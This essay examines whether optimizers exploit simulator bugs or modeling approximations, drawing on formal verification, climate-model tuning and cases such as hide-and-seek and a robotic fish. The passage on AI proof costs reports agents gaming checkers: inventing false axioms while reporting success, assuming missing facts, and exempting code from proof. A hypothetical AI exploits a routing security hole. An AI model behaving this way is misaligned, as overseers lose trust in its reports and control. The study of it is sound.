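For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three formally verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One server relied on a single network read returning a whole request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. Two bugs were in specifications and three in verification tools. Two of the tool bugs could cause a tool to accept incorrect programs. Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in unverified distributed systems and found many protocol errors, even in mature software.

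The compiler CompCert has a similar record. Its developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the C programs it translates. In 2011 computer scientists at the University of Utah described tests of CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. They had reported 325 bugs across all the compilers. In CompCert, six faults that produced wrong results came from the unverified front end. Two more exposed a gap in the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which placed no limit on a number that the real instruction stores in 16 bits. The team found errors in the middle stages, which transform and optimize the program, in every compiler except CompCert, which they had tested for about six years of processor time. Regehr, a member of the team, points out that confidence in CompCert still depends on correct formal descriptions of C and of the processor.

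More recently, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported 13 vulnerabilities in the cryptography libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and the other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about converting data to bytes.

In February, Bhargavan (2026), one of libcrux's developers, wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's paper differs partly because Kobeissi revised it until June, and the two papers may also differ on whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in verified code. Bhargavan also describes nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the small unverified C files around the proved code.

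*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example of a missing specification. An AI agent wrote a program for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, and swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The program passed every proof because nobody had specified the order of the fields. Its first encrypted exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, revealed the mistake.

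AI also produced a verified version of the compression library zlib. Lean (2026) displays the theorem that compressing any data within a size limit and then decompressing the result returns the original. By itself, this theorem does not constrain what the program does with a corrupt file. It would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that shared a format no other program could read. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested the library with many generated inputs and found a buffer overflow in the runtime system that executes Lean programs. Bowne and Spindler (2026) report in *Formally Verified Code* that 105 million runs exposed two bugs, both outside the verified code.

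Errors can also enter through the proof tools. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) identifies ways a tool that translates Rust code into a proof language can distort the code, so that the proof concerns a slightly different program. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The bug responsible affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Lean users can recheck an important proof with one of several independently written kernels.

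These searches support the narrow form of the view. None of them found a program that broke a correct specification after a sound proof. The faults were at the edges of what was proved. In a simulator, those would include the scene loader, the connection to the learning program and any special code for graphics processors that the proof leaves out.

### Smith and Fetzer on proof and the world

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith raised a more basic objection in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Smith begins with an incident in 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because the specification left out the moon too.

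Smith argued that every program depends on a model of the part of the world it deals with, and that a model always leaves things out. A correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and both are written in terms of the model. The proof can show that the two agree, but not how the model relates to the world. Smith therefore thought "correctness" was a misleading word for what such a proof establishes.

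James Fetzer, also a philosopher, made a related argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A mathematical proof can establish facts about an abstract machine whose instructions behave exactly as defined. But a running program is a process in a physical machine, and only observation can show that this machine behaves like the abstract one. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs.

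Fetzer's article caused an uproar, and ten computer scientists replied in the same journal that he had misrepresented the aims of verification and that the sound part of his argument was elementary and already familiar. The logician Jon Barwise compared program verification with the rest of applied mathematics, where a proof also concerns a model and people use it to learn about the thing modeled, as when an engineer calculates the load on a bridge.

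A more practical reply is to list the assumptions and test them. Philipp names several, including the compiler, the random number source and the match between the specification and the published standard. Some of these can themselves be proved, as CompCert's developers showed for much of a compiler. The rest depend on evidence, as Fetzer held, but that evidence is often good.

Fetzer's objection concerns the link between the code and the computer that runs it. Processors rarely fail, and a verified compiler removes much of the remaining doubt. Smith's objection is about the link between the model and the real system, where modeling approximations lie. It matters more for a simulator than for a program that sorts a list, because a simulator stands in for a physical system. Advocates of proof can accept Smith's objection and leave the comparison with reality to validation, as the testing tradition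 does.

### What AI has done to the cost

For a long time, verifying most software was too expensive. Kellison and Appel wrote in 2022 that applying their framework to another equation or method would take substantial effort. As of late 2026, AI agents write many proofs at a small fraction of the former cost.

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, tested this on Curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. The original developers had needed three people and five months of focused work to verify it. The team's system produced a new proof in 11.4 hours for $466.99. This comparison somewhat overstates the system's advantage, because the system started with the specifications of the library's public functions and a trusted collection of mathematical facts. It had to write the intermediate specifications and the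 proofs.

Philipp estimates that AI reduced the human supervision needed to produce verified security software by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate rests mainly on one program, which took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. Much of the resulting software is proven free of run-time errors but not proven to compute the right result.

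The agents also find real bugs. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), an agent could not complete a proof about a hashing routine because the code overwrote some of its own output. The agent drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix. The library's developers found the same bug independently by comparing implementations on test inputs.

An agent that searches for a proof can exploit a weak checker, much as an optimizer exploits a simulator. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations. An audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, and ten of those axioms were false for some inputs. The team had told the agent not to add axioms, but nothing enforced the instruction. Automatic checks now reject new axioms and weakened specifications. Philipp's agent made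 failing proofs pass by telling the tool to assume the missing facts. After Philipp forbade this, the agent marked parts of the code as exempt from proof.

None of these projects verified a physics engine, and cryptography is easier to verify in some respects. Its arithmetic is exact, and published standards often specify the correct output down to the last bit. No comparable standard exists for a contact solver. AI can greatly reduce the work of producing the proof, but someone still has to write down what the solver should compute, including which simplifications of the physics are intentional.

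## The view that the two kinds of error cannot be cleanly separated

Testing code and proving it correct both start from a statement of what the code should compute. Some philosophers and earth scientists doubt that anyone can check a large simulator against such a statement without also relying on how well its results match the world. If they are right, it may be impossible to tell whether some exploits come from a coding error or from a modeling approximation.

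Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz concluded in 1994 that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean establish that a model is true. A natural system such as an aquifer is open to influences that nobody has fully measured, and different models can give the same results, so a model's agreement with data does not establish that it is true.

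*Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* (Jebeile and Ardourel, 2019) sets out and then answers a more practical argument by the philosopher Eric Winsberg. When the equations are complex and nonlinear, scientists can rarely prove that a program's output is close to the exact solution. They show instead that the equations and the numerical method together give results good enough for the purpose. In Winsberg's words, "simulation results are sanctioned all at once". When a result turns out wrong, scientists therefore don't know whether the error comes from the equations or the method of solving them. The physicist Pierre Duhem had made a similar point about experiments, which always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments.

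### Tuning and errors that cancel

Large simulators contain parameters that nobody can measure directly, so modelers tune them, adjusting their values until the whole simulation behaves realistically. The philosopher Johannes Lenhard (2016) notes in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* that the cloud component of a climate model typically has more than two dozen parameters, most without a clear physical meaning. Every such model also has gaps and bugs. Lenhard argues that tuning makes these errors compensate for one another, because modelers judge each parameter by its effect on the whole simulation.

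The bouncing ball shows how this can happen. Suppose the spring-and-damper law describes the floor well, with a true damping of 10 N·s/m. A team that does not know this value simulates the bounce using explicit Euler with a 1 ms step, and raises the damping until the simulated rebound matches the real one, at about 19 N·s/m. This deliberate increase is almost as large as the one caused by the coding error that doubled the damping, and it hides the time-stepping error in the same way.

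The tuned program agrees with experiment on the original floor but not on other floors. On a floor three times as stiff, the real ball would rebound at 0.91 times its impact speed, but the program gives 1.09, so the simulated ball climbs higher with every bounce. An optimizer that could choose the floor's stiffness could exploit this.

### Code without a separate specification

Lenhard visited engineers who simulate absorption columns, large steel vessels used in chemical plants. Their simulation includes a commercial package whose code they cannot read and which people in their field know to be poor. They have added adjustments, which programmers call kluges, to their own code to make the combined program behave as expected in known cases. The kluges have no theoretical justification, so a tester can check them only against the behavior of a faulty package. If the vendor repaired the package,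 the kluges could themselves cause errors.

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that climate models have the same problem on a larger scale. Modelers develop each component to work with the existing ones, including their kluges, and later components come to depend on it. Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to say how much each component contributes to a model's successes and failures.

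Lenhard adds that a cloud scheme without parameter values makes no definite prediction, so nobody can judge whether it is adequate. Modelers choose these values by looking at the model's results. On this view, they cannot finish checking that they have built the model correctly before asking whether it is the correct model.

### Numerical choices that become part of the physics

A finer grid normally brings a program closer to its equations, but Roache (1998), who firmly defends separating the two kinds of error, describes an exception in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*. A large eddy simulation computes the larger swirls in a turbulent flow on a grid and uses a formula for the effect of those too small for the grid. As the grid gets finer, it begins to capture swirls that the formula already covers. The program then counts them twice, so the grid spacing is part of the physical model.

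Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, give an example from ECHAM, the atmosphere component of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's climate model. In cold clouds, ice crystals grow at the expense of nearby droplets. Models with coarse grids have to weaken this effect, and ECHAM does so by requiring a minimum amount of ice before the effect begins. The threshold compensates for the size of the grid cells, but changing it also changes how much the simulated planet warms. It is hard to say whether such a threshold is part of the physics or the numerical method.

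### What happened when a climate model's errors were corrected

The Hamburg model is also the best-documented case of compensating errors. Mauritsen, Bader and colleagues (2019), in *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2 (MPI-ESM1.2)*, describe the correction of three errors that violated the conservation of energy in the atmosphere. The figures are global averages:

- Liquid water in rising air froze without releasing its latent heat, which removed 1.6 watts per square meter (W/m²).
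- The code for rising air did not consistently tell the cloud code whether water was liquid or ice, which added 1.1 W/m².
- The turbulence code used inconsistent heat capacities, which added 0.3 W/m².

For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 W/m². With all three errors present, the model's energy budget was off by only 0.03 W/m², which Mauritsen and colleagues think could explain why the errors went unnoticed for many years. The third error was what remained after another inconsistency in the same code partly cancelled a mismatch of about 8 W/m².

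The errors cancelled in the present climate, but when researchers ran the model in conditions far from today's, the total error grew to several W/m². An optimizer can expose a similar problem in a physics engine by finding conditions in which nobody has checked whether the errors cancel.

The team also changed the calculation of cloud cover. The formula lets clouds fill part of a grid cell once the relative humidity passes a threshold, but an additional condition required the cell to contain cloud water or ice already. A new cloud could therefore form only when the air in the whole cell was supersaturated, so cells tended to be either completely clear or completely overcast. Relaxing the condition increased cloud cover by around 10% and reduced the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere by almost 15 W/m². Mauritsen and colleagues describe the condition as a problematic assumption, whereas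 Mauritsen and Roeckner include the treatment of partial cloud cover among the model's programming errors. Whether the condition counts as a bad approximation or a bug depends on what one thinks the specification was.

The corrected model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles, was an estimated 7 °C, up from 3.5 °C in the previous model. This was enough to make the simulated warming since the nineteenth century roughly twice what thermometers recorded. The new version also included most of the other changes planned for the release, so the corrections may not account for the whole increase. Its low tropical clouds dissipated quickly as the climate warmed, so the simulated Earth reflected less sunlight back to space.

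Mauritsen and Roeckner made shallow convective clouds mix with the surrounding air ten times as fast and adjusted several other cloud parameters. They did not consider restoring the errors. They estimated the effect of each change by running the atmosphere model alone overnight, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer. They aimed for a sensitivity of about 3 °C, and the released model has a sensitivity of 2.77 °C.

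Some of these adjustments are the kind Lenhard means. The humidity at which clouds form higher in the atmosphere was almost the only parameter that brought enough rain to tropical land. Raising it took it further from the values that observations suggest, and Mauritsen and Roeckner do not know why it works. Late in the project, the team found another coding error, in the ocean's vertical viscosity. Correcting it cooled the sea surface by 0.2 to 0.3 °C and required more tuning. The error stayed in the higher-resolution version because its official runs had already begun.

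This supports the argument about tuning, but it also counts against the claim that nobody can tell the errors apart. The team isolated each energy error in its own simulation. They confirmed the repairs without measurements of the real climate, by checking that the heating of a column of air matched the energy supplied to it, as it must in correct code. The corrections also settled whether the energy errors had made earlier versions more sensitive as the climate warmed, as the researchers had feared. The effect remained after the errors were fixed. The team needed the temperature record only to choose a realistic sensitivity.

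### Replies from engineers and philosophers

Roache dismissed the conclusion of Oreskes and colleagues as "worthless semantics and effete philosophizing". He argued that engineers need practical definitions of verification and validation, with an error tolerance and a range of application. If someone uses a program for incompressible flow to simulate a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20, the results will be wrong, but nobody should blame the code.

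This answers Oreskes and colleagues, since Roache never claimed that verification establishes truth. It is less effective against Winsberg, who can accept Roache's definitions and still doubt that scientists can verify a very complex model. Roache himself did not expect a general theorem to show that his tests prove fluid-flow codes correct. He noted that conditional switches and rare combinations of options can hide errors.

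The philosopher Margaret Morrison replied to Winsberg in 2015. According to Jebeile and Ardourel, she accepts that verification and validation are not completely independent, but thinks Winsberg overlooks how systematic the methods for finding and measuring numerical errors have become. In answer to Lenhard's point about parameters, they argue that modelers may alternate between checking the code and comparing it with data while choosing the values, but can do both again separately once the values are fixed. Jebeile and Ardourel expect formal methods to help, mainly in critical fields such as aerospace and defense, but concede that Winsberg's description fits many other models.

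In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) collects cases in which climate scientists did trace errors to a component. When new emissions data made their model too warm, scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States ran it nearly 300 times and traced the problem to the code that simulates clouds. In an earlier comparison of 15 models, some models' results implied that the ocean carried heat in the wrong direction across much of the Southern Hemisphere. When researchers replaced the simulated cloud effects with observed ones, the direction was correct. O'Loughlin suggests that Lenhard and Winsberg's examples of failure may have another explanation, because they come from projects that compared dozens of models differing in many ways at once.

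Lenhard also says that the degree of entanglement varies. A robotics simulator has less entanglement than a climate model, because it usually involves a few bodies and a contact law that fits on a page. Deciding which kind of error caused an exploit is also a smaller task than verifying a simulator, since it requires an accurate solution for only one motion, often a few seconds long.

### A working test for exploits

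The test begins with the stated equations, the parameter values and the motion that scored well. It has three steps:

1. Solve the stated equations independently, by hand or with a second program that shares no code with the simulator and takes very small steps. If the behavior appears there too, the equations permit it. If it does not, the cause is the simulator's code or its numerical method.
2. Refine the numerical method in the original simulator. If the behavior disappears and the results approach the independent solution at the expected rate, it came from numerical error. If the disagreement persists, the code probably contains a bug.
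3. Compare the accurate solution with an experiment. If the real system behaves the same way, the behavior is not an exploit. If the equations permit it and the real system does not, the fault lies in the equations or the parameter values, and separate measurements of the parameters can show which.

The table applies the test to the ball and floor. The numbers are ratios of rebound speed to impact speed.

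| Behavior in the simulator | Independent solution | After refinement | Experiment | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball gains speed, damping sign reversed | 0.85 | Approaches 1.17 | No gain | Implementation bug |
| Ball gains speed, 2 ms Euler steps | 0.85 | Approaches 0.85 | No gain | Numerical error |
| Floor pulls on the departing ball | Floor pulls | Floor still pulls | No pull | Modeling approximation |
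| Ball rebounds at 1.09 from the stiff floor, tuned damping | 0.84 | Approaches 0.84 | 0.91 | Numerical error and a wrong damping value |

In the last row, the test separates two errors that cancelled on the original floor, where an experiment alone would have shown good agreement.

A second physics engine may not provide the independent solution, because engines such as MuJoCo and Drake use different contact laws and can disagree even if neither contains a bug. Refining the time step can also mislead, because the effect of some bugs shrinks with the step, as in the rod program that read its heat source one step late. A tester can catch those bugs by programming the same numerical method a second time and running both programs with the same step. For a short motion, their results should agree almost to the last digit.

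Over longer motions, tiny differences grow with each collision, so two correct programs may send a walking robot along different paths. The tester then has to compare something more stable, such as the average energy gained over many runs. In a large eddy simulation, refinement works only if the tester refines the grid alone and keeps fixed the size of swirl at which the formula takes over.

Checking a program against its specification cannot show whether an exploit is a bug if the specification doesn't cover the behavior involved. A manual may state the contact law but not the order for handling two simultaneous contacts. Two programmers could then write different programs, both correct, and an exploit might work in only one of them. The developers can choose an order afterward, but the exploit becomes a bug only because of that choice. The same problem arises for any of the exploits Lehman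 and colleagues collected where nobody recorded what the simulator was supposed to compute.

A program can also meet its specification and still produce large errors if the specification's tolerance is badly chosen. If each bounce may add up to 1% to a ball's energy, the ball could have 2.7 times its original energy after 100 bounces. Refinement would identify the gain as numerical error, but the code does what the specification allows. Fixed thresholds, such as the speed below which colliding objects do not bounce in Nvidia's PhysX engine, can cause similar problems. A threshold set too high can give an optimizer something to exploit, and the repair is to change the number in the specification.

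## The view that an optimizer will exploit either kind

The kind of error behind an exploit matters to whoever repairs the simulator, but an optimizer responds only to scores. In 1994, describing the system in which the twitching swimmers had evolved, Karl Sims warned that any bug that lets energy leak into the simulated world, or even round-off error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Round-off happens in correct programs too, so the warning covers more than bugs. The page for Sims's film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) mentions outtakes showing some "unexpected methods of cheating".

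Others have since reached the same conclusion. In 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Some creatures moved with such large forces that numerical errors accumulated until their body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey found weaknesses in other engines too, and thought that evolution would almost inevitably run into them. They therefore counted the engine's warnings during each trial and stopped any creature that caused too many. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) likewise predicts that reinforcement learning will exploit even the tiniest inaccuracies in a simulator's physics or rules.

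On this view, the source of an error matters little once an optimizer is searching for high scores. Even if programmers removed every coding error, the modeling approximations would remain, and a thorough enough search would exploit those instead.

### How selection favors errors

A design's score in a simulator is the score it would earn in reality plus an error. An optimizer keeps the designs with the highest simulated scores, and these scores tend to be too high. A coding error, such as a misplaced minus sign, and a modeling approximation, such as a simplified law of friction, can both raise a design's score.

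A small calculation shows how much removing the coding errors might help. Suppose an optimizer compares 1,000 designs that would all perform equally well in reality. Coding errors and approximations each shift every score by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one point. The simulator will then overrate the winning design by about 4.6 points on average, or 3.2 without the coding errors. Even with the coding errors removed, a search through about 250,000 designs would bring the figure back to 4.6.

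Real errors are rarely spread as evenly as the calculation assumes. The overflow in Feldt's aircraft simulation, for example, gave the worst possible braking a perfect score. Removing an error like that can help much more than the calculation suggests. The calculation still shows why a simulator that is good enough for comparing ten designs may not be good enough for searching through millions.

### The argument that the bug is not the real problem

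In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind make a broader argument, drawing on around 60 cases they had collected in which a system satisfied the literal statement of its task without achieving what the designers wanted. In one case, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues think the underlying problem in such cases is "a failure of abstraction" and not the bug, though they acknowledge that the cases may seem irrelevant to the real world, where there are no simulator bugs. The designers described the task in simplified terms and left out a detail that turned out to matter. Similarly, the designers of a system that directs real traffic might assume, perhaps without realizing it, that the routing software has no security holes. A capable enough system could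 find one and use it to raise its score. Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to become more important as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

An experiment without a simulator supports this view. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describes how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved electronic circuits on a physical board. They rewarded a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second but left out the capacitors that normally set the frequency. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by working as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Since the physics was real, the mistake was in assuming that any steady signal would come from the circuit itself.

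The argument shows that correct code would not protect designers from their other false assumptions, but correcting code can still remove individual exploits. Fixing the physics that let the walker slide would have removed that one, and fixing a security hole in the routing software would have removed any exploit that relied on it.

### What the recorded exploits relied on

The table sorts the best-known cases and a robotic fish from 2026. In the fourth column, checking the code means comparing it with its specification. Most of these projects published no detailed specification, so some entries in the third and fourth columns are judgments based on the published accounts.

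| Case | What the search exploited | Kind of error | Would checking the code have caught it? | Did the repair end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers | Energy from integration errors during fast twitching | Numerical error | No, but a shorter time step would have exposed it | Yes |
| Sims's jumpers | A launch into the air when two body parts touched at the corners | Implementation bug | Probably, if the specification covered such contacts | Yes |
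| Cheney's soft robots | Long time steps for small bodies | Numerical error caused by a design choice | No | Apparently |
| Punch's carbon atoms | Low energy for atoms at a single point | Modeling approximation | No | No, another exploit followed |
| Hide-and-seek, surfing on boxes | A force that moves agents even in midair | Modeling approximation | No | No repair reported |
| Hide-and-seek, ramps through walls | Contact between ramp and wall | Unknown | Unknown | No repair reported |
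| Robotic fish | Thrust from small, fast tail strokes | Modeling approximation | No | Yes, by restricting the strokes |

Sims's first simulator used a simple Euler method. In a vibrating spring, explicit Euler adds energy at a rate that grows with the square of the frequency, so such a method can work well for slow paddling and fail badly for twitching. Sims's published system uses a more accurate method that estimates its error at each step and adjusts the step length. The jumpers exploited a fault in the collision code. Forces between two parts of the same body cannot lift the body as a whole, so a test of momentum conservation that included contact between corners would have revealed the fault. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures that evolved after the repairs moved in ways that obeyed the laws of physics.

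The creatures still moved in simplified water. Sims's water resists each moving surface but never moves itself, so a swimmer leaves no wake. This did no harm for Sims's purpose, which was to make the motion look realistic in animations. Sims did not build the creatures, so nobody knows how well they would swim. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a 2025 blog post, similarly distinguishes two uses of simulators in reinforcement learning. Some engineers train a controller in an accurate simulator and install it in the real system. Others use a rough simulator only to check that their training procedure works, then discard the controller. An exploit is a serious problem for the first group but may not matter to the second.

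Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a rule of thumb that gave longer time steps to bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, the lowest of which sank into the ground between time steps. The engine then pushed these cells out with a corrective force, which gave the robots free energy to vibrate across the ground. The program applied the rule as intended, so a reviewer would have found no coding error. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping at the ground, which altered the physics, and raised the minimum body size, which restricted the search. They also changed the calculation of the time step, the only one of the three changes that repaired the numerical method.

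The physicists who worked with Punch had carefully checked their energy model for carbon. Lehman and colleagues do not give its formula, but a well-known one with the same weakness is the Buckingham potential, in which the energy of two atoms at distance r is

E = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶, with positive constants A, B and C.

The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The formula works well at ordinary distances, but as r approaches zero, the first term never exceeds A while the second grows without limit. The energy therefore falls toward minus infinity. A program could compute this formula perfectly and still report that the best structure has all its atoms at one point. Punch's colleagues patched their model to keep the atoms apart. The next search found structures that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

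### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Hiders learned to build shelters, seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million episodes, the seekers were moving a box to a locked ramp, using the ramp to climb onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter.

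Box surfing worked because the designers had simplified how agents move. A person runs by pushing against the floor, but these agents moved by applying a force directly to their own bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could hold on to it and move the box along with itself. This required no error in MuJoCo's calculations. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter, which ended the surfing in many games but did not change the physics.

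Hiders also removed ramps from the game by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which made the ramps pass through the wall. Seekers found that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to a summary of OpenAI's findings by Packt Hub, a technology news site.

The cause of the ramp exploits is less clear. MuJoCo's contacts are soft, so objects overlap slightly when pressed together, and a hard enough push might force a ramp through. A long time step or a coding error could have a similar effect. The published accounts report no test that would distinguish these causes.

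Most of these accounts use the word "bug" anyway, as Lehman and colleagues do for the swimmers. Dharna and colleagues use it even for box surfing, although they also quote OpenAI's explanation that the way the agents move made it possible. Baker and colleagues more carefully attribute the surfing to "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" and list exploits of the physics simulation separately. OpenAI's announcement of the work also mentions both the environment that designers build and the physics engine. On the evidence above, better programming would clearly have prevented only the jumpers' exploit, but someone who read only the word "bug" would conclude that it could have prevented nearly all of them.

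### An exploit without a coding error

The robotic fish is a modern counterpart to Sims's swimmers. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a controller for a soft fish with a single motor that bends its tail. They deliberately chose a simple model of water, in which the force on the tail depends only on its present velocity. For a tail stroke of amplitude A and frequency f,

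v = A·2πf, and thrust is proportional to v².

In the model, a 30-degree stroke once per second produces the same thrust as a 3-degree stroke ten times per second. The model omits the swirling water left behind by earlier movements, which gives real fins much of their thrust. The controller learned a small, fast flutter when the team let it command the motor directly.

Two obvious repairs did not work. When the team limited the motor's speed, the controller reduced the amplitude and raised the frequency. Smoothing the commands kept the motion within the intended frequencies while the fish swam forward, but was much less effective when it reversed. The team finally let the controller choose only the settings of a rhythmic stroke with a maximum frequency. They had fitted the water model to strokes of 1 to 4 cycles per second. In simulation, 97% of the power in the tail's velocity was below 4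 cycles per second with the restricted controller, compared with 44% with the unrestricted one.

The real fish came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 stationary targets in an outdoor pool, without further training. Maloney and colleagues have good reason to expect the flutter to fail on the real fish, but they never tried it.

In some newer simulators, bugs and approximations are harder to tell apart. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of a real or simulated system and use its predictions in place of the equations. The program can run as intended and still make false predictions about situations missing from the recordings. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports tests with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulators were trained on 10,000 rows of recorded walking with no falls. They made accurate predictions about recordings held back from training, but the controllers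 trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulators. In the single-network simulators, the same controllers had fallen in at most 0.2% of episodes. Penalizing the controllers for entering situations where the predictions were uncertain was not enough to fix the problem.

### What a collection of anecdotes can prove

These cases show that optimizers have exploited coding errors, numerical errors and approximations, but they provide almost no evidence of how often each happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32. Nobody counted the searches in which nothing strange happened. Researchers also had to notice an exploit before they could submit it, and a robot flying into the air is easier to notice than one that walks 5% too fast because the simulated floor has slightly too much grip.

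Details can also change in the retelling. Dharna and colleagues write that early hide-and-seek agents on an endless floor ran away forever behind a wall they carried, so the hiders always won. Packt Hub, summarizing the original findings, writes that they ran with a box, and only in rare cases.

The evidence that a repair worked is weaker still, because it is usually just that nobody reported the exploit again. Sims typically evolved 300 creatures at a time for 50 to 100 generations, or at most about 30,000 creatures in a run. The hide-and-seek agents needed more than 10,000 times that many episodes to discover box surfing. Sims's repairs held up in his own searches, but a search of modern size might find another exploit in the same code.

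### Making the simulator's details unreliable

If an optimizer will exploit anything that is reliably wrong, one remedy is to vary the wrong details at random from one trial to the next, so that a controller that depends on any particular detail will often fail. Designers can do this without knowing the correct value, or whether an error comes from the code or the model.

The idea began with research on noise in robot simulations. For *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, using measurements of its sensors and movements. They evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and seeking light under different amounts of simulated noise, then transferred them to the real robot. Behavior in the simulation and in reality matched best when the simulated noise was realistic. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*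 records similar advice from the period, which was to base the simulation on measurements, add noise to the sensors and motors, and calibrate the simulation against the real robot.

By 1997 Nick Jakobi had developed a more radical method, which did not require the randomness to be realistic. The designer identifies the features of the real world that the behavior needs, such as how a sensor reading rises as the robot nears a wall. The designer includes these in the simulation and varies them a little, so that controllers learn to tolerate small inaccuracies. Everything else in the simulation is there only because of how someone programmed it, and the designer varies it so much that no controller can rely on it. The simulation can then be crude and fast. Jakobi used such simulations to evolve controllers for real robots, including one with eight legs.

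Engineers now call the general approach domain randomization. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes the physics version, in which the designer varies the parameters that govern motion. The designer then trains the controller to maximize its average score over many versions of the simulator. Maloney and colleagues varied the fish's body mass by up to 5%, its tail stiffness by 15% and the water model's coefficients by 20%. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), two groups have used domain randomization to train controllers that worked on real particle accelerators with little or no further training.

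### Where randomization falls short

Randomization does not remove an error that every version shares. Suppose the ball simulation has the reversed damping sign, and its designer varies the damping by 20% in either direction. The rebound ratio then ranges from 1.13 to 1.21, so the ball gains energy in every version. The fish's flutter also still works, because raising a water coefficient by 20% increases the thrust from slow and fast strokes equally, and the model still does not distinguish them. Baker and colleagues randomized the rooms, walls and boxes in hide-and-seek, but the agents could push themselves through midair in every game.

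*Physical AI* helps explain these failures by distinguishing two reasons a simulator's motion can be wrong. Either a parameter has the wrong value or the model lacks a mechanism. Varying the parameters can cover the correct value in the first case, but it cannot supply a missing mechanism. Jakobi's method could handle some of the harder cases, for example by letting agents push in midair in only half of the games, but a designer who had thought of that would probably just remove the ability.

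Averaging also leaves room for exploits that score well in only a few versions. Suppose the ball simulation has the correct sign but uses explicit Euler, with a time step of 2 ms in half of the trials and 0.5 ms in the rest. After ten bounces, a ball dropped from 1 m rises to about 23 m with the longer step and about 20 cm with the shorter one. The average is nearly 12 m, so an optimizer rewarded for average height would still favor bouncing. An optimizer scored on its worst trial would not. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* lists a related method, distributionally robust learning, which trains a controller to perform well under any change in the physics within set limits.

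Randomization worked in one of the experiments that Lehman and colleagues collected and failed in another. In the successful case, simulated animals were supposed to learn which objects were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that simply alternated between eating and not eating. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

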